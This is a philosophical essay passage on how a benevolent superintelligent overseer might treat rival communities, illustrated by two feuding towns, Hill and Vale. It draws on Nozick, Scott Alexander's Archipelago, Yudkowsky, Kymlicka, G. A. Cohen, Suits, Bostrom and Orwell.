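These communities needn't be liberal. They can restrict which books circulate, regulate sex, and interfere in people's lives for their own good, though Nozick would forbid a state to do any of this. A commune can tell a member who wants to stop sharing his income that he must keep sharing or leave. Nozick treats communes and nations differently because members of a commune live face to face and can't avoid seeing what offends them. They may also own their land together, which entitles them to decide what happens on it.

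Nozick is much less sure about ordinary villages. He asks whether a majority may ban whatever it finds offensive from the public street, and admits that he has no clear answer. This leaves a large gap, because Hill and Vale are ordinary villages. Nobody founded them by contract, and most of their people never agreed to any terms. Most of the world's faiths and peoples are much more like Hill in this way than like a commune.

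### What an overseer would add

Nozick knew that the real world differs from the one he imagined. People can't conjure up the neighbours they want. Communities get in one another's way, so they need defence and some means of settling disputes. Finding out about other places and moving there takes time and money, and some communities try to keep their members ignorant so that they won't leave. An overseer could greatly reduce most of these problems.

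In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an undiscovered archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives start colonies that ban sexual deviancy, others start colonies where nobody uses slurs, and people who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge.

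Alexander wants separate islands because he thinks "live and let live" breaks down inside a single society. If the state may act only against violence and theft, it must allow tobacco advertisements, which lead more people to smoke. But if it may also act against indirect harms to society, each side can claim that the other's way of life causes such harm, and the old fights over whom to ban start again. With enough islands, each side can live by its own rules without having to win the argument.

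The wizard sets up a united government, UniGov, to keep the peace. Every community contributes to an army to stop any of them from invading another. UniGov also acts against pollution that crosses borders and stops communities from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen. Anyone who wants to leave their community can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight. If a community uses any coercion to keep someone from leaving, UniGov burns the city and salts the fields.

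UniGov relies on threats because its power is limited, but a beneficent overseer could take a person out of a city that wouldn't let her leave. It would hardly burn the city, since the fire would kill her friends along with her captors.

Taxes fund this system. Alexander worries about parents who move to a high-tax island for its schools and leave once their children have grown up. He would charge them extra tax after they leave. The money might go to UniGov rather than to the island they left, so that a lesbian who fled a Christian island, for example, would not have to subsidise it.

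The archipelago began as an online role-playing game, which Alexander describes in another version of the essay. In the game, a world government with transhuman powers, very like an overseer, invited any tribe with a coherent philosophy to apply for a homeland and name the level of technology and magic it thought best for people. The government then held the homeland at that level and kept everyone else out. About two dozen players joined and created liberal democracies, monastic orders, socialist communes, tribes of violent cannibals and an imitation of Plato's Republic in a giant cave. After a year or so, several major players left and the game petered out.

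The game's rule about technology solves a real problem, though the game is not evidence of how real societies would fare. Alexander's earlier game world mixed knights on horseback with mile-long starships, and nobody could explain why the societies with starships hadn't conquered the ones with knights. Traditional peoples have often faced a milder form of this problem. Governments today can give them land and legal rights, but an overseer could also guarantee that no stronger neighbour would ever overrun them.

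The "benevolent dictator" in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* is another machine that runs something like a framework. Its world has different sectors, including religious and traditional ones. It matters a lot who draws the boundaries, because the founders of a community can split it themselves when they quarrel, but if the dictator lays out the sectors, residents have to ask it for a split.

Rivalry would survive on Alexander's islands in a reduced form. Writing in 2014, he expected Atheistopia and Christiantopia to be enemies only in the way Democrats and Republicans are, as opponents both proud to belong to the same larger whole. Hill and Vale could each sing what they liked at home, but the rule against unwanted broadcasts might let Vale refuse to hear the songs about the forty dead, and then it is hard to see how they would play the autumn match. The shrine is a worse problem because there is only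 one, and a framework keeps the peace by giving people separate places.

### Rules that work like laws of nature

Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would choose a small set of universal background rules and would not try to perfect every detail of people's lives. By "rules" he meant ways the world behaves, rather than laws that officials enforce. One existing rule, which he would like to see repealed, is that people grow old, weaken and die. He thought the new rules should work in ways that people can see and predict, and should be few enough for anyone to learn them all. He expected this to make the world easier to understand than any modern legal system.

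Under a background rule against killing, a rifle might not fire at a person. If a Hill man aimed at pilgrims from Vale and pulled the trigger, nothing would happen. No police or courts would pry into Hill's affairs, which a community might like. But people sometimes have good reasons to break ordinary laws, and this rule would be as impossible to break as a law of nature.

Yudkowsky left these rules out of the machine's starting instructions because they were only guesses, and because it is harder to remove a built-in rule than to add one later. He thought the machine should first work out what humanity as a whole would want, and adopt such rules if they were part of that.

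Yudkowsky argued against starting with individuals and having the machine give each person what he or she would want, because a collective starting point can lead to an individual one, but not the reverse. If humanity decides collectively, it can later hand power to individuals. But if the machine starts by making each person's wishes sovereign, nobody has the authority to change how those wishes interact or who counts as a person, so any mistake the programmers made about these things would last forever. With a collective start, humanity could decide later whether to include chimpanzees.

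Yudkowsky's main example is infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult, because that plan exists only in its genes and in its parents' heads. A machine that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might turn it into a quite different kind of being, and the parents' grief wouldn't count. Yudkowsky thought this took a philosophical principle too far, although he allowed that people in the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with it.

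Christian Rovner, a correspondent who decided during the exchange that he was a "pure libertarian", was uncomfortable that a majority could coerce people under this scheme. Yudkowsky asked whether he would want some minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner said no, he wanted people to have power over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that this too was a system for everybody, and that Rovner should go one step further and decline to impose libertarianism on humankind. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a starting point that permits coercion, but he wasn't sure it was correct. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, and had come to think that eliminating such touches would also eliminate a good deal of human nature.

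Yudkowsky's argument shows that a collective start could lead to individual freedom, but not that it would, because a majority able to coerce people would have to choose to stop. A collective start might also rule out some options, since he guessed that humanity's first act might be to impose a bill of rights that binds all its descendants, even if they change their minds. A small people such as Vale would be independent only because everyone else allowed it.

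Starting with individual sovereignty also permits more than Yudkowsky suggests. Sovereign individuals could still agree to form communities as strict as they liked. They couldn't bind anyone who refused, but for a libertarian that is the purpose of individual sovereignty. Yudkowsky's objection that people would be stuck with the programmers' mistakes is stronger, because a libertarian has no such reason to welcome that. Infants are a problem for both sides, because somebody has to decide what happens to a person who can't yet agree to anything.

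### Children, and members who never hear of anywhere else

In later life Nozick held that the only thing a society may force on people is an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights (rights against interference), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. On this basis, Hill may not lock its gates to stop a woman from leaving, but nobody has to pay her bus fare or tell her that other towns exist. A right of exit that includes the knowledge and means to go requires more, because somebody has to provide them.

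Nozick saw that communities might keep their members ignorant to stop them from leaving. But he ruled out compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for people who choose to join a new community, because these treat adults as unfit to decide for themselves.

Alexander makes information about other communities compulsory for children. He imagines conservative Christians who found a happy community, then have a daughter who is an atheist and a lesbian. She may be too young to know that she can leave, or her parents may have taught her that wanting to leave is wicked. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and requires every child to take a class from one of its representatives. The class teaches children about the other communities, a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and how to reach the nearest person who can get them out. Its list of communities starts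 with the capital, which accepts anyone, and ends with the offer of a ship.

Someone has to decide what counts as brainwashing, and Alexander himself argues that liberal peace needs a neutral principle, one that doesn't appear to let one philosophy judge the others. The class can stay neutral while it covers only geography. When it reaches the massacre, an overseer that knows who killed the forty pilgrims must either teach the truth and contradict at least one town in front of its children, or skip the subject and let some children grow up with a falsehood that helps keep them at home.

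People who put freedom of association first would scrap the class. They think outsiders should not interfere in a community that lets its members leave, and that anyone who can correct how a people raises its children can end that people within a generation. Their opponents answer that a right to leave does little for someone whose upbringing has made leaving unthinkable. They are especially concerned about a girl whose elders taught her little besides housekeeping and found her a husband before she was old enough to object.

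One compromise is for the overseer to help a community protect itself against outsiders but not against its own members. For instance, the overseer would defend Hill's land but would not help Hill punish a heretic. This settles many cases, but not what to do about knowledge, because keeping Vale's preachers out of Hill also prevents Hill's daughters from hearing them.

Alexander's UniGov lets every community choose how much information it receives from outside. The adults who sign the charter can reasonably accept such limits for themselves, but their grandchildren never agreed to them. An overseer could soften the rule by keeping broadcasts out of Hill while privately answering any resident's questions. But a woman who has never met anyone who doubts that the prophet's bones are under the shrine won't think to ask whether they are.

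It seems that an overseer should at least offer something like the class, since people can't use a right they have never heard of. The class could be short and taught without questioning the community's beliefs, but it would still be an intrusion, and some communities would hate it.

### The cost of leaving

An overseer could make the journey free, find newcomers a house and teach them the local language. Alexander doubts that cheap travel is enough to let people leave. Americans can move to Canada without much trouble, or to another state with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but hardly any do so for political reasons. They have property, friends, family and jobs where they are, and he thinks the people who can leave a country are mostly refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich.

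Some of those ties would matter less under an overseer, which could replace the property and perhaps the job, but not her mother. If her parents' refusal to speak to her again counts as coercion by the community, UniGov would have to make them spend time with a daughter they believe is damned. If it doesn't, any community can cut a person who leaves off from everyone she loves without breaking a rule. Freedom of association protects the parents' silence as much as her departure. The overseer could carry letters and bring together relatives who secretly wanted to meet, but it would struggle to do more.

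Nozick raises a related problem about communities that change. "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a better answer than "If you don't like it here, leave", because leaving is hard for someone who has formed attachments to a place over forty years. He proposes that people joining a community insist on a contract that compensates them if it departs from an agreed structure. They could then use the money to leave. This would work for an adult who joins a commune and reads the contract before signing. It would do less for a child born in Hill, who signed no contract and whose main loss wouldn't be financial.

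Alexander hopes that the right to leave will also help people who stay. If workers can always move to a communally owned factory down the road, the owners of their current factory will have to treat them better. This is Nozick's bidding argument, and it works only if a community needs its members. An overseer that fed and housed everyone would remove much of the members' bargaining power, because a community that lost its baker would still have bread.

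The people who leave a strict community are likely to be the ones who would have argued for changing it. As they leave, those who remain increasingly agree with one another, and the rules may get stricter. Alexander expects that something close to true freedom of association would put nearly everyone in the community they deserve. That is hard on a doubter in Hill who stays to look after his father and has fewer people to talk to every year.

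## The view that group belonging is worth keeping for its own sake

Under framework rules, Hill lasts as long as enough people choose to live there. If its young people leave for the capital one at a time, nobody has broken a rule, and the overseer does nothing while the dialect, the bread and the feast days disappear. Defenders of group belonging think a mind that wished people well would do more. It might pay for a school that teaches in the dialect, or stop outsiders from buying up the houses. They have five main arguments, which don't all support protecting the same things.

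### Belonging as a need

The oldest argument goes back to Johann Gottfried Herder, an eighteenth-century German philosopher, and owes much of its present fame to the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin. On Berlin's reading, people need to live among others who share their language and ways about as much as they need food. Berlin agreed, and thought people also need recognition, which means that others see their group as having some standing. Applied to an overseer, the argument is:

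1. People need to belong to a group they regard as their own, and they suffer without one.
2. Food, safety and entertainment don't meet this need.
3. A beneficent overseer would see to people's basic needs.
4. So it would make sure that people have such groups.

Berlin also warned his fellow liberals that these needs turn destructive when neglected. If he was right, an overseer that dissolved Hill's identity to get rid of Hill's hatred might end up with more hatred.

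Belonging can also feed hatred, as Berlin knew. In remarks published in The UnPopulist's *Isaiah Berlin on the Inherent Atavism in Populism*, he describes people who believe their group was once united and innocent, and who therefore look for whoever spoiled it. The enemy may be capitalism or a foreign state.

The economist Amartya Sen blames much of this violence on the idea that one of a person's group memberships matters more than all the others. A Hill man may also be a father, a beekeeper and a reader of detective novels, as are some people in Vale. He is easier to incite to kill them once he has been persuaded that he is only a Hill man.

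Sen wants people to keep belonging to groups, but to have many memberships and decide for themselves which one matters when. A defender of the argument from need can accept this, but it changes what the overseer should protect. If the overseer sorted everyone into peoples and gave each its own schools and spokesmen, it would strengthen the one membership that Sen worries about. It might do better to fund a beekeepers' association with members in both towns. One reply is that a beekeepers' association has no part in burying people's parents or naming their children. Some memberships go deeper than others, and people have killed for most of the deep ones.

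### Culture and choice

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka starts from freedom, which makes his argument attractive to liberals who distrust talk of peoples and their needs. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) he says that freedom involves choosing among options, and that a person's culture both supplies the options and gives them meaning. A young man in Hill can become keeper of the shrine. Without the rites, the stories and neighbours who know what a keeper is, he would just be someone who sweeps a room. So:

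1. To live freely, people need options that mean something to them.
2. Their culture is what gives options meaning.
3. For most people, only the culture they grew up in does this well.
4. An overseer that wanted people to live freely would therefore keep their cultures going.

Kymlicka also argues for protecting cultures rather than just tolerating them, because he thinks no state has ever been neutral between them. A state has to run its schools and courts in some language and close its offices on some group's holidays. If the majority's culture has always had public support, it seems unfair to deny a minority the same. A superintelligence could avoid part of this problem by speaking to everybody in their own dialect, but it would still have to decide which of the two towns' dialects their children use when they play together at a school it pays for.

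The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron denies that people need a whole culture. His 1992 article *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* takes its picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie, who had gone into hiding after Iran's Ayatollah Khomeini called on Muslims to kill him over a novel. Rushdie stayed in hiding for nearly a decade. McKinnon recounts in *Issues in Political Theory* that several of the novel's publishers and translators were attacked and one was killed.

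Waldron describes a cosmopolitan who lives well among fragments of many cultures. Such a woman might live in the capital, speak the Hill dialect to her mother, cook Vale food, support a foreign football team, and practise a form of meditation she learned from a book. Her choices mean a lot to her, although no single culture supplied them. If she isn't missing anything, people need cultural materials but can do without a culture of their own, and the third premise is false. Waldron also warns that communities "do not come ready-packaged", and that communal loyalty consists as much of old hatreds of the neighbours as of old customs.

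One can reply that the woman depends on a single culture more than she notices. She reads, works and argues in the capital's language and under its laws, and she overlooks this because everyone around her does the same. Her fragments also depend on the places they come from. If nobody lived in Hill, the dialect she speaks to her mother would soon disappear. This is a reason to keep Hill going, but it treats the people of Hill as suppliers to the capital, which isn't how they see themselves.

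Kymlicka's emphasis on freedom can also count against a culture that wants to be left alone. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* argues that people can fully evaluate their own values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. An overseer that accepted this would want more than one culture to survive, but it would also want Hill's children to know a good deal about Vale. Some Hill parents would regard that as an attack on the culture the overseer was supposed to protect.

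### What people with a shared past owe one another

Most people think they owe more to their family, friends and community than to strangers. Samuel Scheffler (1995), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, calls these "associative duties". A man may have to help his brother before a stranger, even if the stranger's need is somewhat greater, and he may have to bear a higher cost to do it. Scheffler's lecture neither defends nor rejects such duties, but it does point out that they make up much of what people ordinarily mean by morality. They suggest another argument for protecting Hill:

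1. People who share a history as members of a group owe one another special care.
2. Giving and receiving this care is part of a good life, and it requires that the group exist.
3. A beneficent overseer would preserve what people need for this part of a good life.
4. So it would protect such groups.

The first premise is easier to accept for families than for peoples. Thomas Hurka asks in *The justification of national partiality* whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's children, which nearly everyone approves of, or one's race, which most people condemn. If shared history is what matters, Hill is more like a family, because its people built the terraces together and fed one another through bad winters, while members of a race need never have done anything together. But a shared history can also include wrongs. If men from Hill murdered the forty pilgrims, Hill's people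 also inherit a shared debt to Vale.

David Miller (2005) thinks nations pass the test, because national identity has value in itself and a nation can't work as an ethical community unless its members accept special obligations to each other. But he holds that the duty not to violate basic rights is strictly impartial, so no benefit to compatriots, however large, justifies violating the basic rights of outsiders. Hill may spend its school money on Hill's children, but it may not burn down Vale's bakery to help its own baker. Davis (2021) argues in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* that sharing a nationality gives people reasons to favour each other only in certain contexts or with certain goods. For example, a Hill man might owe other Hill people a place at the feast but not priority in a lifeboat.

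Scheffler describes two objections to associative duties. One is that people can acquire duties only by doing something to take them on, not just by being born somewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the duties between brothers, who didn't choose each other. The other objection is on behalf of outsiders. Suppose A, B and C have equal claims on one another until A and B join a club, which Scheffler calls The In Group. A and B must now put each other first, which weakens C's claims on them but not their claims on C. A and B already enjoy a membership that C lacks, and now they also get extra help from each other.

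A defender of special duties within relationships might answer that a rewarding relationship requires a commitment to put the other person first. Such relationships are among the best things in life, so morality must allow these commitments, and the duties come from them. Scheffler doubts that this would satisfy someone who objects to the duties. It shows at most that two people may favour each other, not that they must, and it leaves out the interests of people outside the relationship. Someone might add that people need the assurance of a duty, as they do with promises. But love often gives enough assurance, and even if believing in a duty is useful, the duty may not exist.

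C's complaint is strongest when the people who favour each other are rich and C is poor, so a beneficent overseer who made sure that C lacked nothing material would remove much of it. C could still complain of having no group to belong to, but the remedy for that is to help C find one. Whether people may put one another first or must do so also matters less here than in moral theory, because an overseer can protect their opportunity to do it without deciding whether they are obliged to.

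The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks people should give their first loyalty to humanity as a whole, since nobody chose which country to be born in, but she doesn't ask them to abandon smaller loyalties. Following the Stoics, she pictures each person surrounded by circles of family, neighbours, country and finally all human beings, and she wants people to draw the outer circles inward. They may still give special care to those near them, mainly because people would care for each other badly if everyone tried to look after everyone. This is sensible advice in a world without a superintelligence, but a superintelligence could look after all the world's children at once, probably better than their parents could, and the practical reason for special care would then be much weaker.

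Anyone who finds that conclusion repellent probably thinks a parent's care has value apart from its results. *Is there a genuine tension between cosmopolitan egalitarianism and special responsibilities?* (2008) accepts that some relationships are valuable in themselves, but argues that none is valuable unconditionally. That seems about right for Hill, whose people's care for one another can be worth protecting for its own sake and still lose some of its claim to protection if it depends on keeping Vale down.

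### Keeping what exists

The arguments so far show why people should have groups, but perhaps an overseer could design better ones. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, gives a reason not to swap. Cohen was a political philosopher of the left, but he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could take their place. His argument, extended to peoples, is:

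1. When something valuable exists, there is a reason to keep it that doesn't apply to a possible replacement.
2. Many peoples, faiths and towns are valuable things of this kind.
3. So an overseer should keep them, unless a replacement would be a great deal better or some weightier reason applies.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first premise with Michelangelo's *David*. If Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue and used its rare material to carve an even more beautiful Eve, Cohen would say he should not have, because *David* matters as the particular thing it is and not just for how beautiful it is. Other things matter because of their relation to somebody, like the wedding dress that a woman keeps although she could buy a finer one. Hill's feast day might matter for both reasons.

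Cohen doesn't oppose all change. He thought that All Souls, his Oxford college, should keep its identity but not stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has gained plumbing and electricity over the centuries without losing its identity, but that a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be much harder to accept. An overseer could likewise rid Hill of damp and infant deaths, but moving the feast to a more convenient site would not preserve it.

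Cohen wouldn't even want to eliminate all of humanity's bad features, such as envy, because they are part of what makes people the creatures we cherish. Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to protecting a rivalry as well as an identity. If Hill lost its low opinion of Vale, it might be a nicer place but not quite the same one. But Cohen also held that justice always overrides the bias. So Hill could keep its sarcasm, but it couldn't bar Vale's people from a shrine to which they had a just claim.

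Bader's (2013) review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, shows that the bias is hard to make precise. If an existing thing *x* has intrinsic value *x* and an extra value Δ(*x*) because it exists, then *y* should replace it only when *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*). Suppose Hill's way of life is worth 100, existing adds 20 to the value of anything, and the overseer could replace Hill's way of life with one worth 110 or one worth 125. The overseer should reject the first, which gains only 10, and accept the second, which gains 25.

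But the replacement will also exist once the overseer has made it. If its own bonus of 20 counts, the comparison for the first replacement is 130 against 120, and the bias cancels out. Cohen could refuse to count the bonus in advance, but then people should dread the change beforehand and see nothing to regret afterward. Bader also considers someone who makes the wrong choice. If the overseer wrongly installs the replacement worth 110, switching to the one worth 125 gains only 15, which is less than the bonus of 20 for what already exists, so the overseer should stick with its mistake. Most present-day peoples came out of conquests and mergers that a conserving overseer would have prevented, and by this reasoning it would now have to protect those peoples.

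Bader also asks whether bad things that exist should count as worse because they exist. Suppose the feud between the towns is worth −10 and counts for another −5 because it exists. Replacing it with a new quarrel worth −12 would then look like an improvement on −15. Once the new quarrel existed, it would count as −17, so a quarrel worth −14 would look better still. Each replacement would look like an improvement but leave the towns worse off. Anyone who applies the bias only to good things has to explain why.

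Bader takes this as a reason to think existing things have a status that people should respect, rather than extra value that they should add up. Others give history a larger role. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has just finished the *Eve* and wants to destroy it for a still better work. Destroying it seems much less bad than destroying *David*, which people have admired for centuries. On this view, a thousand-year-old pilgrimage has a stronger claim than a club founded last spring. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that even someone who wants only to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a value. So the overseer wouldn't need any special bias to hesitate to abolish Hill.

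Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead bases the reason on people's attachment to the things that make up their lives, including things of no great value. Losing these things hurts. Quigley thinks the tendency to become attached is worth keeping in moderation, because someone who is always ready to trade up never enjoys what he has. This account fits group identities well, since nobody has to show that Hill's bread is better than other bread. It also explains why people want to restore what they have lost. If a government suppressed the dialect twenty years ago, there is a strong reason to bring it back for those who remember speaking it, and the reason fades as they die.

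If the reason to preserve a culture depends on people's attachment to it, a culture that nobody cares about any longer has no such claim. Jacob Nebel, whose view Quigley discusses, thinks that some things deserve preservation for their own sake because continuing is good for them, whether or not anyone values them. An overseer who accepted Nebel's view might have reason to keep a language alive even if its last speakers were glad to drop it. Quigley's view seems more plausible for things people value as their own, such as dialects and feasts, because it is hard to picture these as having an interest in their own future.

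### Communities small enough to matter in

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition might dissolve some group attachments, but his 2008 essay *Dunbar's Function* gives a reason to want small communities. It starts with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared the size of primates' groups with the relative size of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Relative neocortex size explained 76% of the variance in group size across 36 genera. For humans, the same relation predicted groups of 148, with a confidence interval of 100 to 230.

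Yudkowsky considers Dunbar's figure of 150 more or less bogus. Hunter-gatherer bands usually have 30 to 50 members, and researchers who studied guilds in the online game World of Warcraft found them most cohesive at about 50. Dunbar himself calculated that a group of 150 primates would spend 43% of its time on social grooming, which makes 150 look more like a ceiling than an ideal. The essay's argument depends only on the weaker claim that minds like ours suit groups far smaller than a world of billions.

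In a hunter-gatherer band, someone who disliked a rule could talk to the person who made it or, if that failed, leave with a few friends. Most people now live under rules made by people they will never meet. They also compare themselves with the richest and best-looking people on Earth, because the media show them little else. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which Harvard students preferred earning $50,000 among peers on $25,000 to earning $100,000 among peers on $200,000, and he suspects they were right about what would make them happy. A commenter replied that migrants seem to prefer the opposite, since they move to richer countries. Another commenter knew immigrants to Canada who had been despondent for a while because they earned more but ranked lower. None of this is strong evidence, but most people have felt the discomfort Yudkowsky describes.

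In a small community it is easier to be the best at something, or to do something important that thousands of others aren't already doing. Yudkowsky doesn't think people in a crowded world can fix this by inventing specialities, because being the world champion at playing tennis with a football would feel artificial. Belonging to a separate people is a less artificial way to have fewer rivals. The best poet in a small hill dialect has perhaps three, and her listeners care who is best.

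An overseer would be the most remote chief in history, and Yudkowsky guesses that this remoteness causes some of the fear of even a friendly AI. The overseer could listen to everyone. But members of a small band could also change their chief's mind, and people would have few chances to change the mind of an overseer that is nearly always right.

The argument supports nations less than their defenders might hope. A country of fifty million is one of the oversized societies that Yudkowsky complains about, and even a town of three thousand is twenty times Dunbar's number of 150. Eight billion people would make about 53 million communities of that size, and many of these could be choirs, workshops or gaming guilds not based on shared ancestry. A people can help such groups by giving them a common language and an audience, but it doesn't follow that every community needs a people of its own.

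Yudkowsky ends the essay by imagining that the need for separate communities might pass. If people became more intelligent and could keep track of more relationships, and if this ability grew faster than the population, all thinking beings could eventually form a single real community. Herder, on one reading, also combined his love of variety with the hope that history would culminate in a purified Christianity. Yudkowsky says only that a single community could exist. He thinks people should be slow to alter their own minds, so an overseer that followed his view would have to work for a long time with minds that need small groups. Even afterwards, people who all knew each other might still belong to different peoples, much as friends support different teams.

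### Whether any identity would do

Suppose an overseer leaves the adults of Hill and Vale alone but raises their grandchildren in a new town called Dale. Dale has its own songs, bread and feast days, and its people are as fond of it as anyone ever was of Hill. The old towns' relics go into a good museum. In an exchange published in *Shaping Identity* in 2019, a questioner asked Rabbi Michael Abraham why all nations shouldn't likewise be merged into one very rich human identity, with the past kept in books and heritage sites. Abraham, who regards identity as a psychological fact and not a value, saw no reason to oppose this, although he wasn't sure it was possible.

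Once Dale is running, the arguments from need and choice give little reason to oppose it, because the children belong somewhere and have options that mean something to them. *Dunbar's Function* would give a reason only if the town were too big. The argument from shared history is hard to apply, because Dale has no past yet but will have one in fifty years. Only Cohen objects for the sake of Hill itself, and his bias would protect Dale too as soon as it existed.

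The grandparents have the strongest complaint. For many of them, being from Hill includes wanting Hill to go on after them, and they would watch their grandchildren grow up as strangers. Their wish is partly an external preference, since it concerns how other people will live. An overseer that always deferred to it would let the old choose for the young, but ignoring it would leave out much of what the identity means to those who have it.

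Generations also overlap, so there is never a time when all the grandparents have died and no child has learned the songs. A planned replacement would therefore always take something from people who still cared about it. This overlap makes the case for protecting existing identities stronger than the separate arguments suggest, but it gives much less reason to preserve Hill if the grandparents themselves have lost interest in it.

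## Rivalry as a pastime once there is nothing to fight over

An overseer would have less reason to interfere with the autumn football match than with anything else that divides Hill and Vale. The match doesn't require anyone to die, and both towns would have more time for it once people no longer had to earn a living. Some people expect contests between groups to matter more in such a world, because there would be so little else to strive for. Whether that would be good depends on how contests affect the people who care about them.

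### Obstacles that people choose

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defends the insect in Aesop's fable that plays all summer and dies in the winter. He thought game-playing could be defined exactly, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). Making a task harder for no reason is irrational elsewhere in life, but games require it.

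The longer version of the definition has four parts. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball between two posts. It has permitted means, such as kicking. Its rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball by hand. The players accept these rules because they make the game possible. The New Statesman (2019) gives the example of a mountain climber, who would refuse a helicopter ride. A man crossing the same mountain to fetch a doctor would gladly accept one.

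Suits then imagined a world in which machines supply everything people need. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* describes how the people there tire of travel, talk and beaches and turn to games. They build houses by hand even though they could have one just by asking, so carpentry has become a game in which every obstacle is unnecessary. Suits concluded that games are what remains worth doing in a utopia. Contests between groups would thrive there, because no machine can remove an opponent without ending the game.

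*Suits' Utopia and Human Sports* (2019), one of many critiques of *The Grasshopper*, accepts that people in Suits's world might play games but denies that they would have to. They could do mathematics for the joy of it, or lie in the sun without getting bored. Suits could reply that mathematics would be a game too, but that would stretch the meaning of "game".

The same article raises a problem about these people's psychology. Suits supposes that medicine has cured all their psychological troubles, so that nobody competes for love, attention or admiration. People like that may not care about beating anyone. If they have ordinary human minds instead, they will have plenty to do besides play games, because they will fight over who ranks highest in their society. An overseer that left people's minds alone would be looking after ordinary people, whose rivalries would survive but might not be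 confined to games.

Suits didn't expect his utopia to last. Its people come to feel that a life of only games is scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and eventually they outlaw the computer-built ones. Carpentry then becomes serious work again, and games go back to being a pastime. A town with nothing left but football might likewise come to treat it as more than a game.

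### Purposes that come from other people

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world, where people's efforts are no longer needed for anything practical, and asks what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if it ever caught it. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of the same title, mentions one of the book's examples, tiny robots that exercise a person's body while he sleeps. A Hill striker could then get fit without training, so his only reasons to train would be that the rules required it or that he liked it.

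In a 2024 interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia*, Bostrom said that people can give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. The goal has to include limits on how one may reach it, since otherwise it would be quicker to ask a machine to put the ball in the hole. Some people will feel this is pretence, because nobody needs the ball to go in. He thinks real purposes could survive as well, and that most would come from other people. If A wants B to have what she wants, and B wants A to do a certain thing himself, then A has a purpose that no machine can take over. Bostrom admits this sounds contrived, but he thinks traditions often work this way, since a rite doesn't continue if the believers send robots to perform it.

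Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds the case of A and B gimmicky and offers a more natural example: playing in a competition that one's community cares about, such as the World Cup. Hill's goalkeeper is in this position every autumn, when a few thousand people want him to stop the ball and would not be satisfied if a machine did it for him.

People have to care about a contest before it can give anyone a purpose, which favours old rivalries over new ones. An overseer could start a contest tomorrow between people born in odd and even years, but hardly anyone would mind losing it. People in Hill and Vale already care about their rivalry.

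Hill and Vale might come to care more about their match. Bostrom compares small reasons for action, such as keeping up a tradition or honouring one's ancestors, to stars that nobody can see by day, because people overlook them while war and want are more pressing. If an overseer dealt with war and want, he thinks, it would be right to give these smaller reasons more weight. But the ancestors whom Hill and Vale honour include the forty dead, so people who took the match more seriously to honour their ancestors might also sing the songs louder.

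### Substitutes for war

The psychologist and philosopher William James opposed war but thought his own side underestimated it. In *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910), he warned that military feelings would not give way until somebody offered better substitutes. Bunk's *conscription for peace* recounts his belief that our ancestors had bred pugnacity into us and that thousands of years of peace would not breed it out. James also admired some of what soldiers learn, such as hardihood and discipline, and he understood why many people find peaceful utopias "mawkish and dishwatery" (quoted in Scene4).

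His remedy was conscription rather than sport. The young would serve for some years in an army that fought nature instead of other people. *The Military Spirit and Pragmatism*, a 1910 notice in The Spectator, described a rich young man who had been going abroad to rough it and would now have to drive a dust-cart, which it called no more disgusting than roughing it and much more useful.

An overseer that emptied the bins itself would spoil this plan, because much of the work's appeal was that somebody had to do it. James's recruits could still drive the cart, but they would be playing a game in Suits's sense. Contests may therefore be the closest thing to James's remedy that such a world could offer.

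In *The Sporting Spirit*, written after the Dynamo Moscow football team toured Britain in 1945, George Orwell called sport "an unfailing cause of ill-will" and said that the visit could only have made relations with the Soviet Union slightly worse. He described serious sport as "war minus the shooting". He allowed that people can play for fun on a village green if they pick sides on the spot, but he thought that savage feelings appear once they believe a loss will disgrace some larger group. The match between Hill and Vale is played on a village green, but the prestige of two towns is at stake.

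Orwell's evidence was thin. Frank McNally points out in *(No) Danger Here* that he didn't attend any of the matches. Orwell also wrote that international contests lead to orgies of hatred, but The Spectator's *war minus the shooting is not actually war* objects that he should have written "can lead". And since he was writing in 1945, just after a world war, he might have given sport more credit for leaving out the shooting.

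Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) suggests that mild games won't satisfy everyone. It distinguishes the wish to be recognized as other people's equal from the wish to be recognized as their superior, which Fukuyama calls megalothymia. Equal rights largely satisfy the first wish, but people with the second need outlets, and he names business, politics, sport and dangerous pursuits such as mountaineering. He thought that in Europe the World Cup had replaced war as the main way for nations to compete to be number one. An overseer would leave people little to decide in business and politics, so more of the ambitious would turn to sport. Fukuyama also feared that people with no just cause left to fight for would, out of boredom, fight against the one that had already won.

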